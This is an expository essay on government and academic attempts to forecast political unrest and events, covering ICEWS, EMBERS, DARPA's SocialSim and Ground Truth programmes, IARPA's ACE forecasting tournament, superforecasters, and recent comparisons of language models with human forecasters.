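The *Wired* article appeared in February 2011, the month protesters brought down Hosni Mubarak, and criticised the Pentagon's software for failing to predict the uprising. Members of the ICEWS team replied on Predictive Heuristics that the project covered only Asia at the time. Their reply is fair, since the 29 countries were all in the US Pacific Command's area and none was in the Middle East or North Africa, where the uprisings took place.

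A worldwide ICEWS might not have predicted the uprisings either. The same post describes a later model that used event data and correctly predicted 199 of 286 onsets of conflict, with 33 false alarms, but only four civil wars began in the period set aside for testing. The model gave Senegal a probability of about one in four the month before its war, and never gave Nigeria, Syria or Libya a probability above one in ten.

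Schrodt pointed out that the lesson of the Arab Spring depends on how one explains it. If social media caused it, Africa was the next place to watch. If unrest had spread from country to country, as it did across Europe in 1848, the next place to watch was Central Asia. If it was a freak event, modelling it was pointless, and governments should prepare to withstand surprises.

The armed forces adopted ICEWS anyway. The Pacific and Southern Commands tried it in 2010 and 2011, and Lockheed Martin began to move parts of it into a planning network at US Strategic Command. A Pentagon briefing by Schmorrow (2013) quotes General Douglas Fraser of Southern Command as saying "W-ICEWS is my ISR". The W stands for worldwide, and ISR for intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance.

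By about 2015 the system had become a programme of record, with a regular place in the defence budget, and a classified version ran on the Strategic Command network. *Data Analytics Programs Help Predict Global Unrest*, an article from AFCEA, a professional association for military communications, reports that the system used 100 models, covered 177 countries and drew on 6,000 news sources, and that each story entered the database 10 to 15 minutes after it arrived.

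Lockheed Martin's favourite example was Paraguay, where analysts using ICEWS forecast a possible political crisis three months before parliament removed the president in June 2012. One such success means little without a count of the false alarms in other countries. On its product page, *Integrated Crisis Early Warning System (ICEWS)*, Lockheed Martin claims an accuracy of more than 80% in one passage and more than 90% in another, but doesn't say how common crises were.

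Researchers got the ICEWS event data in March 2015. A post republished by the NYU Center for Data Science estimated that ICEWS had cost about as much as the US National Science Foundation spent on all research in international relations and comparative politics over the same years. *ICEWS Events of Interest Ground Truth Data Set*, published by Lustick, O'Brien and colleagues, lists the past crises needed to check the forecasts, but its catalogue entry now says that it is no longer supported.

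### EMBERS and protests that people announce

A forecast of "rebellion in Indonesia" gives an embassy little help in deciding which streets to avoid on a given day. IARPA wanted more exact forecasts. In August 2011, according to the civil liberties site Privacy SOS, it invited bids for the Open Source Indicators programme. IARPA's *Open Source Indicators* describes the aim as to "beat the news" by combining early signs of an event from many public sources. "Open source" here means information that anyone can obtain.

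The best-documented result comes from EMBERS, a system for forecasting protests in ten Latin American countries. *'Beating the news' with EMBERS* (Ramakrishnan, Butler and colleagues, 2014) describes it in detail. From November 2012, EMBERS e-mailed about 40 alerts a day directly to IARPA, without human editing. Five models produced the alerts. Each alert gave the date and city of a protest, the group that would protest, their reason and whether to expect violence, and included a probability.

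| Model | What it used | What led to an alert |
|---|---|---|
| Planned protest | News, blogs, tweets, Facebook event pages | A phrase such as "plan to strike" in the same sentence as a future date |
| Volume | Counts of protest words, exchange rates, event data, use of the anonymity network Tor | A combination of levels that had gone with protests in the past |
| Query expansion | Tweets | Clusters of tweets with words that had newly become linked to protest |
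| Cascades | Tweets | A topic spreading fast from users to their followers |
| Baseline | The list of past protests | The same kind of protest, in the same place and on the same weekday, at least twice in three months |

The planned-protest model ignored tweets that fewer than 20 people had retweeted, to avoid alerts about protests that only one person had proposed. Query expansion started with a few words such as "protest" and "march", found words that often appeared beside them, and searched again with those until the list stopped changing. In Venezuela in 2014, this added "toilet paper" to the list, because people were protesting about shortages of it. A final step removed duplicate alerts and those likely to be of poor quality.

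MITRE, a non-profit organisation that does research for the US government, judged the alerts. Its analysts read newspapers and compiled a monthly list of protests. An alert could match a protest if it named the right country, gave a date within seven days of the protest, and was sent by EMBERS before a newspaper reported the protest. Each possible match received a quality score from 0 to 4, with up to one point each for the date, place, reason and group. The scoring procedure then paired alerts with protests to get the highest total score, using each alert and each protest at most once.

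Suppose that on 10 February EMBERS forecasts that teachers will protest over wages in Caracas on the 18th, but students protest there over wages on the 20th, and a newspaper reports it on the 21st. The alert gets 1 − 2/7 = 0.71 for the date, a full point each for the place and the reason, and nothing for the group, for a total of 2.71. Its lead time, counted to the newspaper report, is 11 days. An alert sent a few hours after a protest could therefore still count as a forecast if no newspaper had reported the protest yet.

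Muthiah, Butler and colleagues (2016), in *EMBERS at 4 years*, set the results beside IARPA's targets, which appear here in brackets.

| | Month 12 | Month 24 | Month 36 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average lead time in days | 3.9 (1) | 7.5 (3) | 9.8 (7) |
| Precision | 0.59 (0.50) | 0.94 (0.65) | 0.87 (0.80) |
| Recall | 0.80 (0.50) | 0.65 (0.65) | 0.79 (0.80) |
| Quality, out of 4 | 2.57 (3.0) | 3.1 (3.25) | 3.4 (3.5) |

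These are good results for real forecasts that outsiders scored. Still, the precision of 0.87 can include alerts with the wrong city or day. In a country with protests every week, an alert with the wrong city could easily be matched to a real protest, so the quality score matters more than precision. EMBERS missed its quality target every year, though by less each time.

Ramakrishnan and colleagues compared EMBERS with a simple method that assumed protests would continue at the rate of the past three months. EMBERS scored about 0.4 points higher on quality, and a full point higher when a forecast also had to be within 300 kilometres of a protest to count as a match. Its advantage was largest in months of great upheaval, and in ordinary months the simple method did about as well. In one month's comparison of the five EMBERS models, the baseline model, which used only the list of past protests,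 averaged 3.0 for quality, and none of the other four scored higher.

Muthiah and colleagues also tested the system without some of its sources. Without social media, recall fell by a third but the average lead time rose by 30%. With social media alone, the lead time fell by more than half. They explain that people chat on Twitter about what is happening now, while organisers announce their marches in the traditional media in advance.

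Advance announcements also account for most of what EMBERS forecast correctly. A trade union organising a large protest has to tell people the day and the hour, and a program can read the announcement. During the huge Brazilian protests of June 2013, which began over bus fares, about 68% of the alerts came from the planned-protest model. EMBERS missed the start of these protests but forecast their growth and their spread to the cities hosting an international football tournament. In Mexico in October 2014, after the disappearance of 43 students, it forecast the rise in protests about three days ahead.

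Some of the failures had small technical causes. Early in 2015 the EMBERS team changed the software that recognises dates. The new package did not support Portuguese, so the team translated its Spanish rules, but the translations worked badly. When about a million Brazilians demonstrated against President Dilma Rousseff that March, the planned-protest model could not read many of the dates, and EMBERS failed to forecast the size of the protests. In Mexico, protesters wrote the date of their demonstration on 1 December 2014 as "#1Dmx", which EMBERS did not recognise as a date.

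Better software can fix errors like these, but not the late alert in Brazil in 2013. Muthiah and colleagues classify unrest by whether people know its cause and timing beforehand. For planned protests, people know both. A forecaster can predict small recurring protests, such as the weekly gathering of the mothers of the disappeared in Argentina, from the calendar. With spontaneous unrest, the anger is well known but nobody knows what will set it off. Many governments raise bus fares, but hardly any of the increases bring millions of people into the streets. Muthiah and colleagues left the question of how to identify those few to further research. They thought it might be impossible to forecast the start of something like the rise of Islamic State, though a model could follow it once it was under way.

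### Three million programmers

While EMBERS had to predict a few hundred protests a month, DARPA's SocialSim challenge required teams to predict the behaviour of a very large number of individuals. Teams received 30 months of records from GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, and had to simulate what its users would do next. *The DARPA SocialSim Challenge* (Blythe, Ferrara and colleagues, 2019) describes an entry that simulated about 3 million people, who together took 30 million actions on 6 million repositories, GitHub's name for project folders.

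Blythe and colleagues tried six kinds of simulated user. Some inferred future links from the network of people and projects, and others modelled the timing of each person's activity. Broadly the most successful method was much simpler, and assumed that people would keep acting as they had before. If Ana's past actions were 70% uploads to her own project, 20% comments on a friend's and 10% copies of other people's code, the simulation drew each of her next actions at random with those probabilities.

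When a person's habits are stable, a forecast based on their long-run average is hard to beat. Suppose Ana averages ten uploads a month, with a standard deviation of three. This random variation gives even a perfect forecast an average squared error of 3², or 9. A forecast based on her average over 30 months adds only 9/30, for a total of 9.3. A forecast that treats last month's figure as the new normal adds another 9, for a total of 18, because last month's figure varies as much as next month's. A model that looks for recent trends also risks mistaking random variation for a change in her habits.

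Some users do change, and a better model could predict their behaviour more accurately. But it would have to detect the change early, from very little evidence, since the average user in this simulation performed only ten actions. It would also have to avoid predicting lasting changes for the many users who are merely having a busy month. Over 3 million people, small errors of that kind can easily outweigh the gains on the few whose habits have shifted.

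The method relies on programmers' past habits, so it cannot predict when thousands of them will rush to one project because somebody has found a security flaw in it. It does well on average because such days are rare.

Scoring can make the baseline look better than it is. *Forests of Uncertaint(r)ees* (2025), a paper on forecasting armed conflict, found only marginal gains over simple benchmarks across all countries, because most outcomes are zero. It then tested simulated forecasts with known amounts of error and concluded that these small differences in score probably reflect sizeable differences in quality. The benchmarks ranked higher in countries without violence, but the new models clearly beat them where violence occurred. A warning service should report the two groups separately, because its users care mostly about the countries where violence occurs.

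### DARPA's judgement in 2025

When DARPA opened the MAGICS programme in 2025, it wrote that big data and machine learning had at first raised hopes of breakthroughs in predicting systems such as economies and populations, but that current methods had "fallen short of expectations". Romero explained why in a webinar for applicants.

Romero said that the link between what researchers can observe and what they want to measure is unstable. A count of angry tweets may be a good measure of public anger one year and a bad one the next, after the angriest people have moved to another site. Romero also described social systems as non-ergodic, which means that a long record of one case does not reveal everything that could have happened. Thirty more years of data on Egypt, for example, would not show how often a country in its position has a revolution. Romero said existing techniques also fail to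 find true causes, use too many variables, and take too little notice of what psychologists and other scientists already know about behaviour. Models then go out of date, as those of the Political Instability Task Force did.

A research agency has a motive to call existing methods inadequate when it is launching a replacement. In the 2008 briefing that reported the first ICEWS successes, O'Brien also said that the Pentagon had "no reliable, validated means" of answering important questions about human behaviour, and proposed a laboratory of simulated societies that would provide such means by the end of 2013. The results of EMBERS and SocialSim support a narrower criticism than DARPA's, which is that machines had become good at forecasting what people have announced or do habitually, but were still poor at forecasting when people will break with habit.

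Applicants to MAGICS had to measure their methods against existing ones. DARPA told them to avoid "toy problems" and simulated systems, though an earlier DARPA programme had used invented societies as its test bed. Each project could pay for no more than one person's full-time work for a year. DARPA closed the call on 10 July 2025. Its programme page lists the work as under way but does not include the winning teams or any results.

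## Pooling the judgement of many forecasters

Software that reads the news can forecast a march that a trade union has announced, but it is less useful for forecasting whether a prime minister will resign by Christmas, because there are too few similar cases to fit a model. Between 2010 and 2015, IARPA's ACE programme put such questions to thousands of people. Scholars disagreed about whether anyone could do much to improve political judgement, and *Forecasting Tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) presents the programme's forecasting contest as a test of the rival views.

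### A contest with a control group

Five research teams each recruited their own forecasters and had to answer the same questions, submitting probabilities every day. An independent evaluator scored them alongside the simple average of a control group's forecasts, according to *The Aggregative Contingent Estimation Program*, a US government case study.

Daily scoring rewards a team for being right early. Suppose a question stays open for 100 days and the event happens on the last day. A team that says 50% for 90 days and 99% for the final ten has an average Brier score of 0.225. A team that says 80% on all 100 days gets a better score, 0.04, even though its forecast never reaches 99%.

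After two years, the Good Judgment Project, led by the psychologists Barbara Mellers and Philip Tetlock, was ahead of the control group by about 70%. This exceeded IARPA's goal of 50% and the combined gains of the other four teams. Recruitment may account for some of the difference. Forecasting took about an hour a week, and the other teams struggled to find and keep enough people. Good Judgment paid its forecasters only a couple of hundred dollars a year in gift cards but told them how they were doing, and many spent dozens of hours a week forecasting. IARPA (2017) later released the project's data, which include millions of forecasts.

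### What training, teams and selection added

The project also ran experiments on its own forecasters. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) reports those from the first two years. The forecasters were not representative of the public. They needed a university degree and took about two hours of tests, nearly two-thirds had some postgraduate training, and 83% were men.

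In the first year the researchers randomly assigned about 1,600 forecasters to different ways of working. Some worked alone, some worked alone but could see the spread of everyone else's forecasts, and some worked in online teams of up to 25, whose members could share news articles and criticise each other's reasoning. Some people in each group took a 45-minute course in probability, which taught them to start from how often similar events had happened, average several estimates where they could find them, and watch for overconfidence. Another course, on imagining different scenarios, helped less.

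At the end of the year the project took its 60 best forecasters, roughly the top 2%, called them superforecasters and put them in five teams of twelve. The table gives average scores from the second year for questions that stayed open at least a month. These are doubled Brier scores, so answering 50% to every yes-or-no question would score 0.5.

| Second-year forecasters | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
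|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, no training | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.26 |
| Alone, trained | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| In a team, no training | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| In a team, trained | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Superforecaster teams | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.07 |

In the middle weeks, training lowered a lone forecaster's score by 8%, and joining a team lowered it by 18%. Compared with an untrained forecaster working alone, a trained team member scored 28% lower and a superforecaster 51% lower. The effect of training was small, but it lasted. *Developing expert political judgment* (2016), which followed the experiment over all four years, found that less than an hour's teaching improved scores by between 6% and 11%. However, trained teams did slightly worse than untrained ones in the first week of a question.

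The superforecasters' result is harder to interpret because the project left no equally good forecasters in ordinary teams for comparison. Their lead reflects a combination of talent, strong teammates and effort. They made an average of 7.8 forecasts per question, against 1.6 in ordinary teams, and so took account of more of the news as it came in.

Luck was not the main reason for the superforecasters' accuracy. If 2,000 people guess coin tosses, the 60 best will be back at the average the next year. The superforecasters did not fall back to the average, and *Identifying and cultivating superforecasters as a method of improving probabilistic predictions* (Mellers et al., 2015) reports the same for a second year running. *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Tetlock, 2015), a study of 743 forecasters, found that the better ones tended to score higher on tests of reasoning, political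 knowledge and open-mindedness.

What superforecasters mostly had was better resolution, meaning the ability to give high probabilities to events that happen and low ones to events that don't. A Brier score splits into parts:

Brier score = calibration error − resolution + variability

Variability depends only on how common the events are. Suppose 30 of 100 events happen. Someone who says 30% every time is perfectly calibrated, has no resolution and scores 0.21, all of it from variability. A second forecaster gives 60% to 40 of the events, of which 24 happen, and 10% to the other 60, of which 6 happen. That forecaster is also perfectly calibrated, but has a resolution of 0.06 and so scores 0.15. A minister could trust both forecasters' probabilities, but the second forecaster's are more useful because they separate the likelier events from the less likely ones.

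Calibration was good in every group, except that forecasts of 100% made early in a question's life were right only about 70% of the time. Mellers and colleagues blame this on people who made a confident forecast and never revised it.

### The rule for combining forecasts

The method relied on both good forecasters and a formula for combining their forecasts. Mellers and colleagues say their best formula gave some forecasters more weight than others, discounted old forecasts and then "extremized" the result, which means moving it further from 50%.

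The formula works with log-odds. A probability of 0.7 is odds of 7 to 3, or 2.33, and the natural logarithm of 2.33 is 0.85. A probability of 0.5 has log-odds of 0, and 0.3 has −0.85. With a weight w for each forecaster, adding up to 1, the rule is

L = w₁ × ln(p₁ / (1 − p₁)) + w₂ × ln(p₂ / (1 − p₂)) + …

P = e^(aL) / (1 + e^(aL))

where a is the factor that pushes the answer outwards.

If three equally weighted forecasters give probabilities of 0.7, 0.7 and 0.8, their log-odds are 0.85, 0.85 and 1.39. The average is 1.03, which converts to a probability of 0.74. Averaging the log-odds is equivalent to taking the geometric mean of the odds. If a is 2, the average log-odds double to 2.05 and the probability rises to 0.89, higher than any of the three forecasts.

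If the third forecaster has the best record and gets half the total weight, the pooled figure is 0.75 before the push and 0.90 after it. The weights matter less than the push here because the three forecasters roughly agree.

Whether a group should be surer than its surest member depends on what each person knows. Suppose all three began at 50%. If they then read the same newspaper article, they have one piece of evidence between them, and 0.74 is about right. If each instead found an independent clue, the evidence adds up, and the correct step is to add their log-odds rather than average them, which gives 0.96. Real crowds are somewhere in between. The project estimated the factor from data. In the government case study's example, an average of 70% becomes 90%, which implies a factor of about 2.6.

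The cost of being wrong goes up too. These are single Brier scores, on the scale from 0 to 1.

| Pooled forecast | If the event happens | If it does not |
|---|---|---|
| 0.74 (average of log-odds) | 0.07 | 0.54 |
| 0.89 (log-odds doubled) | 0.01 | 0.79 |

Doubling improves the score by 0.06 when the event happens and worsens it by 0.24 when it doesn't. It improves the average score only if events like this one happen more than 81% of the time, so the factor has to come from the forecasters' past record, not from taste.

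Doubling the log-odds creates another problem when the aim is to warn of rare disasters. If the crowd gives a coup a 10% chance, the adjustment lowers that to 1.2%. This may well improve the average score over a hundred questions, but it would also remove the one forecast that might have prompted somebody to look more closely.

A prediction market pools judgements without a formula. People trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, and the price serves as the probability. The Good Judgment Project ran markets alongside prediction polls, in which people state probabilities directly. The polls were more accurate than the markets once the project used its formula to combine the forecasts.

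The design of a prediction market also affects its accuracy. *Crowd Prediction Systems* (2016) compared two designs, using over 1,300 forecasters and 147 questions. Markets where a program always quotes a price were more accurate than markets where a trader has to find another trader willing to take the opposite side. In both markets and polls, small crowds of proven forecasters did better than large crowds.

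### Did they beat the intelligence analysts?

In November 2013 the *Washington Post* columnist David Ignatius reported that the project's top forecasters had done about 30% better than the average for intelligence analysts who could read intercepts and other secret data. People have repeated this claim about superforecasters ever since, but it is much weaker than it sounds.

The only direct comparison used a prediction market on the intelligence agencies' classified network, where analysts traded for points so that nobody had a financial stake in a war. DARPA had cancelled an earlier market, the Policy Analysis Market, a day after it was announced in 2003. The classified market received about 190,000 forecasts from 4,300 people, but hardly any of the forecasts appeared in finished intelligence reports (Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz, 2022, *Obstacles to Harnessing Analytic Innovations in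 Foreign Policy Analysis*).

Seth Goldstein, an IARPA programme manager, and colleagues compared the Good Judgment Project with the analysts' market on 139 questions from 2013 and 2014. The project's best method scored 34.7% better, at 0.15 against the market's 0.23 (lower is better). Their paper remained unpublished. Members of the consultancy Arb reviewed it in *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* (2022) and objected to how people had been using it.

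Their main objection is that the two sides pooled their forecasts differently. The project polled its forecasters, weighted them by record and expertise, and moved the pooled probability closer to 0 or 100%. The analysts had only a market price. When the project's own forecasters traded in a market, they did about as well as the analysts, and a simple average of the project's forecasts was notably worse than the analysts' market. A large part of the 34.7% advantage may therefore come from the project's formula, which nobody has tried on the analysts' forecasts.

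Goldstein's team also picked the winning method from about twenty candidates after seeing the results, but this is not a serious problem because several others came within 2% of it. A bigger problem for the popular version of the story is that the method drew on thousands of ordinary volunteers as well as a few dozen superforecasters. The market's forecasts also don't necessarily reflect what specialists know, because analysts chose their own questions. An expert on the Horn of Africa may have been betting on the price of the rouble.

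Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler, who work for Good Judgment, the company that grew out of the project, concede most of this. They say there are no data on whether any superforecaster was more accurate than any analyst. A market made up only of superforecasters started a year later, and its accuracy was not statistically different from that of the method that had beaten the analysts. This is indirect evidence in the superforecasters' favour, from different questions in a different year. The 30% figure cannot have come from Goldstein's finished study, because fewer than a fifth of the questions had closed when the column appeared.

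A fairer test of analysts might use the prose they normally write. Stastny and Lehner (2018), in *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports*, took 99 forecasts from 41 reports by senior analysts and posed them as questions on the classified market. To turn the prose into numbers, they asked five other experienced analysts to read each report and state the probability it implied.

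The reports were vague enough to make this hard. On 22 of the 83 questions with more than one reader, the readers' figures were at least 50 percentage points apart. The average error was 0.416 for the reports and 0.302 for the market. On this scale, a forecast of 70% for an event that happens has an error of 0.3.

Newer information explains little or none of the gap. The market's questions opened 13 to 237 days after the reports came out, but its lead was smallest where the delay was longest. Readers who adjusted the reports for later events still missed by 0.394.

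David Mandel, a Canadian defence researcher, reanalysed the data and found a comparison that Stastny and Lehner had left out. The five readers had also given their own forecasts before opening each report. *Too soon to tell* (Mandel, 2019) shows that these private forecasts had a Brier score of 0.194, practically the same as the market's 0.188. The readers' interpretations of the reports scored worse, at 0.252, and readers who forecast badly themselves also made the reports look bad, with a correlation of 0.98 across the five. Mandel concludes that the study mostly measured the readers rather than the reports.

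Both the analysts and the market also put too much probability on events happening. The calibration figures in Stastny and Lehner's paper imply that only about 18 of the 99 events occurred. Giving every event a 0% chance would have produced an average absolute error of 0.18, clearly better than the market or the reports. Under squared error, which penalises large misses more heavily, the same forecast also scores about 0.18 and roughly ties with the market. Of the 15 events to which the market gave between 60% and 80%, four occurred.

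The reports were still worth reading. In 37 cases a reader moved their own forecast away from the report's after reading it, and in 32 of those the new forecast was better than the old one. The analysts had evidently described the relevant forces well enough for a colleague to see that their conclusion was wrong.

Arb looked for other contests between forecasters and experts and found few good ones. In the best of them, forecasters and health professionals did about equally well. A well-run poll of careful amateurs, combined using the formula, seems about as good as anything the agencies have shown in public. Whether secret information or deep expertise would add to it is still unknown, and the agencies could find out cheaply by having their own analysts answer the same polls.

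### What kind of question

All these results concern questions with a deadline and an outcome that everyone would agree on. A typical one asked whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office before 1 January 2012, and a forecaster could begin by looking up how often Italian prime ministers leave office. Questions in the first two years stayed open for 102 days on average, and the longest for 418 days.

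Even within that span, accuracy fell quickly the further ahead people forecast. Untrained people working alone scored 0.46 in a question's first week, barely better than the 0.5 they would have earned by always answering 50% on a yes-or-no question. The superforecasters scored 0.25 in the first week, about what the untrained people managed in the last week, when newspapers had already reported much of the answer. Skill therefore gave the superforecasters a lead of a couple of months. The scores can't show how much of that advantage would remain when forecasting five years ahead.

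Good forecasting methods can still produce bad forecasts of some events. One question in September 2011 asked whether a clash involving government forces would kill a civilian in the South or East China Sea by the end of the year. The best forecasters started at about 20%, the base rate for a four-month period, and reasonably lowered their estimates as the time remaining shrank. On 11 December a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death with a piece of broken glass. Trained teams had an average score of 1.44 on the question, where 2 is the worst possible. Untrained people working alone, who had followed this reasoning less closely, did slightly better, with 1.31.

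An agency can often turn a broad worry into short questions like these, but a crowd can answer the short questions well and still leave the broad one open. In an example invented by Stastny and Lehner, "Will Country X become unstable?" becomes whether two militias will kill at least 100 people in one week before a certain date.

### Pairing people with machines

ACE relied on human effort, and few people will revise a hundred forecasts a week. In 2017 IARPA followed it with a programme to combine human forecasters with software. IARPA's *Hybrid Forecasting Competition* argues that machines can process far more data than an analyst can but lack an analyst's finer judgement.

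A team led from the University of Southern California won a four-year grant and built a system called SAGE. Unlike in ACE, people made their forecasts after seeing information from machine-learning models, according to USC Viterbi's *It's Not Magic, It's Science* (2020). For instance, someone forecasting next month's oil price might start from a statistical projection and adjust it for a war that the projection did not account for. SAGE then pooled the human and machine forecasts, giving more weight to recent ones and to better forecasters, and corrected for overconfidence.

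The competition included 398 questions and 1,085 users. According to *Hybrid forecasting of geopolitical events*, the combined system was more accurate than a version that used people alone. Skilled forecasters also did better when they could see a machine's forecast than when they had only the historical data.

The models in SAGE needed a data series to work from, so they could help much more with numbers that had a long history, such as an oil price, than with one-off events, such as a resignation, which were in effect left to people.

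### Language models as forecasters

Language models, the kind of software behind ChatGPT, have disrupted that arrangement because they can read the news and answer a question about a resignation. Two ongoing comparisons track how well they forecast. ForecastBench, maintained by the Forecasting Research Institute, asks yes-or-no questions. A program generates half of them from data such as share prices and conflict records, and the other half come from prediction markets and forecasting sites. Metaculus, a forecasting website, sets its own questions and lets software enter the same contests as people.

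On ForecastBench, the typical member of the public once ranked second, behind the superforecasters. By October 2025 they had dropped to 22nd, and language models held most of the places above them. The superforecasters were still first, with a Brier score of 0.081 against 0.101 for the best model. The institute projected from the trend that models would match the superforecasters around November 2026, with a margin of error from December 2025 to January 2028.

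The results on Metaculus are similar. Lu (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters*, tested models on 464 Metaculus questions. The best models seemed to beat the crowd's combined forecast but did much worse than a group of experts. Metaculus also ran contests between teams of bots and teams of professional forecasters in four successive quarters from mid-2024. The professionals won all four, though chance could explain the margin in one.

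By May 2026 the best standard models were close to the Metaculus crowd and about 16 points behind professional forecasters, on a scale where the models were gaining 0.9 points a month. Specialist firms add software that makes the models search repeatedly and check their reasoning, which Metaculus estimates is equivalent to about nine months of progress. Allowing for that, Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* put the best systems at about 31 points in July 2026, against 36 for the professionals.

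In the spring 2026 Metaculus Cup, people came first and second and a bot built by the company Preseen came third. The contest had only about fifty questions, so luck had a large effect on the rankings. Partway through the summer contest, the top ten included two bots and only two of the people from the spring's top ten, and Preseen's bot was fortieth. Stronger models have come out since then, so the small gap between people and bots in the summer is a poor basis for assuming that people are still ahead.

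Tests on past questions tend to overstate how well language models forecast, because a model's training data may include the outcome, or its search tool may find an article written afterwards. Kapoor and Narayanan found this kind of leakage in the civil war models. Telling a language model to ignore information about the outcome does not fix the problem. The contests on Metaculus avoid it because nobody knows the answers yet.

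Kapoor and Narayanan predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially those working in teams, at forecasting geopolitical events. They think most of the remaining error comes from chance events like the stabbing in the Yellow Sea. Astral Codex Ten disagrees with them about most things but calls this their hardest prediction to refute, and expects another year or two of scores to settle it.

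Even if AI systems never outperform the best human forecasters, they are far cheaper. ACE needed thousands of volunteers and months of recruiting. Astral Codex Ten paid one firm $8 to estimate the chance that Americans will catch half as many colds by 2040, and got an answer of 7% in five minutes. A rival system gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster said between 5% and 10%, depending on how one read the question. An agency could put thousands of questions a day to such a system and see which answers changed.

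The agreement between the three is somewhat reassuring, but they may all have reasoned from the same published facts. Also, 2040 is fourteen years away, while the longest question in ACE's first two years closed after fourteen months.

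## Testing research methods on simulated societies

A forecast about a real country can fail because the forecaster misunderstood the causes, or because they understood them and were unlucky. Nobody can look up the country's rules to find out which. Repeating a study shows whether its result recurs, but not whether the researchers explained it correctly. DARPA's Ground Truth programme avoided this problem by using artificial societies whose builders knew the rules. SocialSim simulated the users of a real website, so its researchers could only compare its output with what those users did.

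### Four invented worlds

Four teams each built a society of agents, small programs that make decisions, follow rules and affect one another. Two research teams, from the University of Chicago and the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory, then studied all four societies without seeing the code. In each society, the research teams took three tests, which covered explaining, predicting and prescribing (Naugle, Russell and colleagues, 2022, *The Ground Truth program*). They went through all three in three successive rounds, which lasted nine, six and six months.

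| World | Builders | What happens there |
|---|---|---|
| Urban life | George Mason University and partners | People in an invented city work, eat, rent homes and make friends. |
| Financial governance | Raytheon BBN | People seek money and happiness, join groups that compete for money, and vote on policies that favour some groups. |
| Disaster response | University of Southern California | People threatened by a hurricane act on their own estimates of the danger to themselves and their families. |
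| Geopolitical conflict | Wright State Research Institute | In a state with an insurgency and food shortages, people's actions change the surroundings to which others then react. |

The builders wanted plausible but unfamiliar worlds. In *Groups, governance, and greed*, Rager, Leung and colleagues (2021) explain that they based the financial world on established theories of behaviour but did not copy them exactly, because social scientists would have recognised the originals. In their world nobody is born or dies, there are no weekends, and the weather never changes.

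The urban world had some rules that nobody could guess from ordinary life. In *Urban life*, Züfle, Wenk and colleagues (2021) gave each agent a social status that starts at 0.5, rises by 0.07 with every new friend and falls by a fifth every midnight. An agent whose status reaches 0.9 can pay to stand in an election, and the winner "ascends" to a better world and disappears from the city. An agent whose status stays below 0.1 for three nights tries to join a flash mob, a gathering of lonely people who share a hobby. An agent who made no friends would do so after ten nights.

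### Asking for data

At the start of a test, the builders gave the research teams a small package of data. In the urban world it included the road map, detailed records from ten recreation sites and the diaries of 100 people. To learn more, a team wrote a request for a survey, more diaries or an experiment. Evaluators from Sandia National Laboratories, an American government research centre, checked each request and passed it to the builders, who ran it in the simulation and returned the results through the evaluators. The two sides could not talk directly, because the research teams did try to get the rules from the builders.

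At first the limits resembled those of real fieldwork. A survey in the urban world could reach at most 20% of the population. In the financial world, agents answered fewer surveys over time, understated their ages and overstated their wealth. The builders of the financial world also included variables that had no effect.

Unlike anyone studying a real society, the researchers could order an experiment that changed one thing in the financial world, such as who belonged to a group, and kept everything else exactly the same. Without intervention, the simulation would repeat itself step for step, so any difference between two runs came from the change.

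The limits on data frustrated the research teams, who did worse than the organisers had hoped. The evaluators therefore asked the builders to release more data for the second round and to keep their worlds about as complex as before. The third round had more complex worlds, but the research teams received all the observable data for the predict and prescribe tests.

### Scoring a causal diagram

An explanation was a diagram of variables joined by arrows, where an arrow from A to B means that the program uses A to calculate B. Naugle and colleagues illustrate this with the economist Thomas Schelling's model of segregation, in which households of two colours live on a grid. Each household counts its neighbours of each colour, adds the two counts, and is happy if its own colour makes up a large enough share of the total. An unhappy household moves to a random empty square.

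The model has five variables (location, similar neighbours, other neighbours, total neighbours and happiness) and seven arrows:

- location → similar neighbours
- location → other neighbours
- similar neighbours → total neighbours
- other neighbours → total neighbours
- similar neighbours → happiness
- total neighbours → happiness
- happiness → location

Suppose a research team finds the variables location, similar neighbours and happiness, but also includes income, which does not exist in the simulation. The team correctly draws the arrows from location to similar neighbours, from similar neighbours to happiness and from happiness to location. It also draws arrows from income to happiness and to location.

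| | Guessed | Correct | In the true diagram | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variables | 4 | 3 | 5 | 3/4 = 0.75 | 3/5 = 0.60 |
| Arrows | 5 | 3 | 7 | 3/5 = 0.60 | 3/7 = 0.43 |

The team has found every arrow between the variables it knows about. It still misses four of the seven arrows, because they involve the two variables it never discovered. The evaluators also gave partial credit for causal paths, which this example leaves out.

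All correct arrows earn the same credit, however much they matter. In Schelling's model, a team would lose as much for missing the arrow from other neighbours to total neighbours, which is just arithmetic, as for missing the arrow from happiness to location, which makes the colours separate. The builders also had to decide by hand whether a research team's variable, such as "contentment", was the same thing as their own "happiness", and Rager and colleagues acknowledge that this matching was subjective.

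### The scores

The research teams were fairly good at naming variables that existed in the simulated worlds, but poor at identifying the causal links between them. Naugle, Krofcheck and colleagues (2022), in *What can simulation test beds teach us about social science?*, report a precision for variables of between 0.5 and 1, and a recall of between 0.06 and 0.62. For the causal arrows, precision ranged from 0 to 0.43 and recall from 0 to 0.27. In the last round, the financial world had 45 variables and 144 arrows. The Johns Hopkins team found about 26 of the variables. It drew nearly 80 arrows and got about 22 right, a precision of 0.28 and a recall of 0.15.

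The predict and prescribe scores are the share of answers that counted as successful. Each cell in this table gives the predict score first and the prescribe score second. The evaluators could not score the tests on the geopolitical simulation because of a fault in its results.

| World | Team | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urban life | Chicago | 17% / 25% | 35% / 100% | 32% / 100% |
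| Urban life | Johns Hopkins | 33% / 25% | 4% / 100% | 28% / 100% |
| Financial governance | Chicago | 14% / 67% | 11% / 50% | 50% / 33% |
| Financial governance | Johns Hopkins | 14% / 67% | 20% / 33% | 75% / 83% |
| Disaster response | Chicago | 25% / 87% | 13% / 40% | 44% / 83% |
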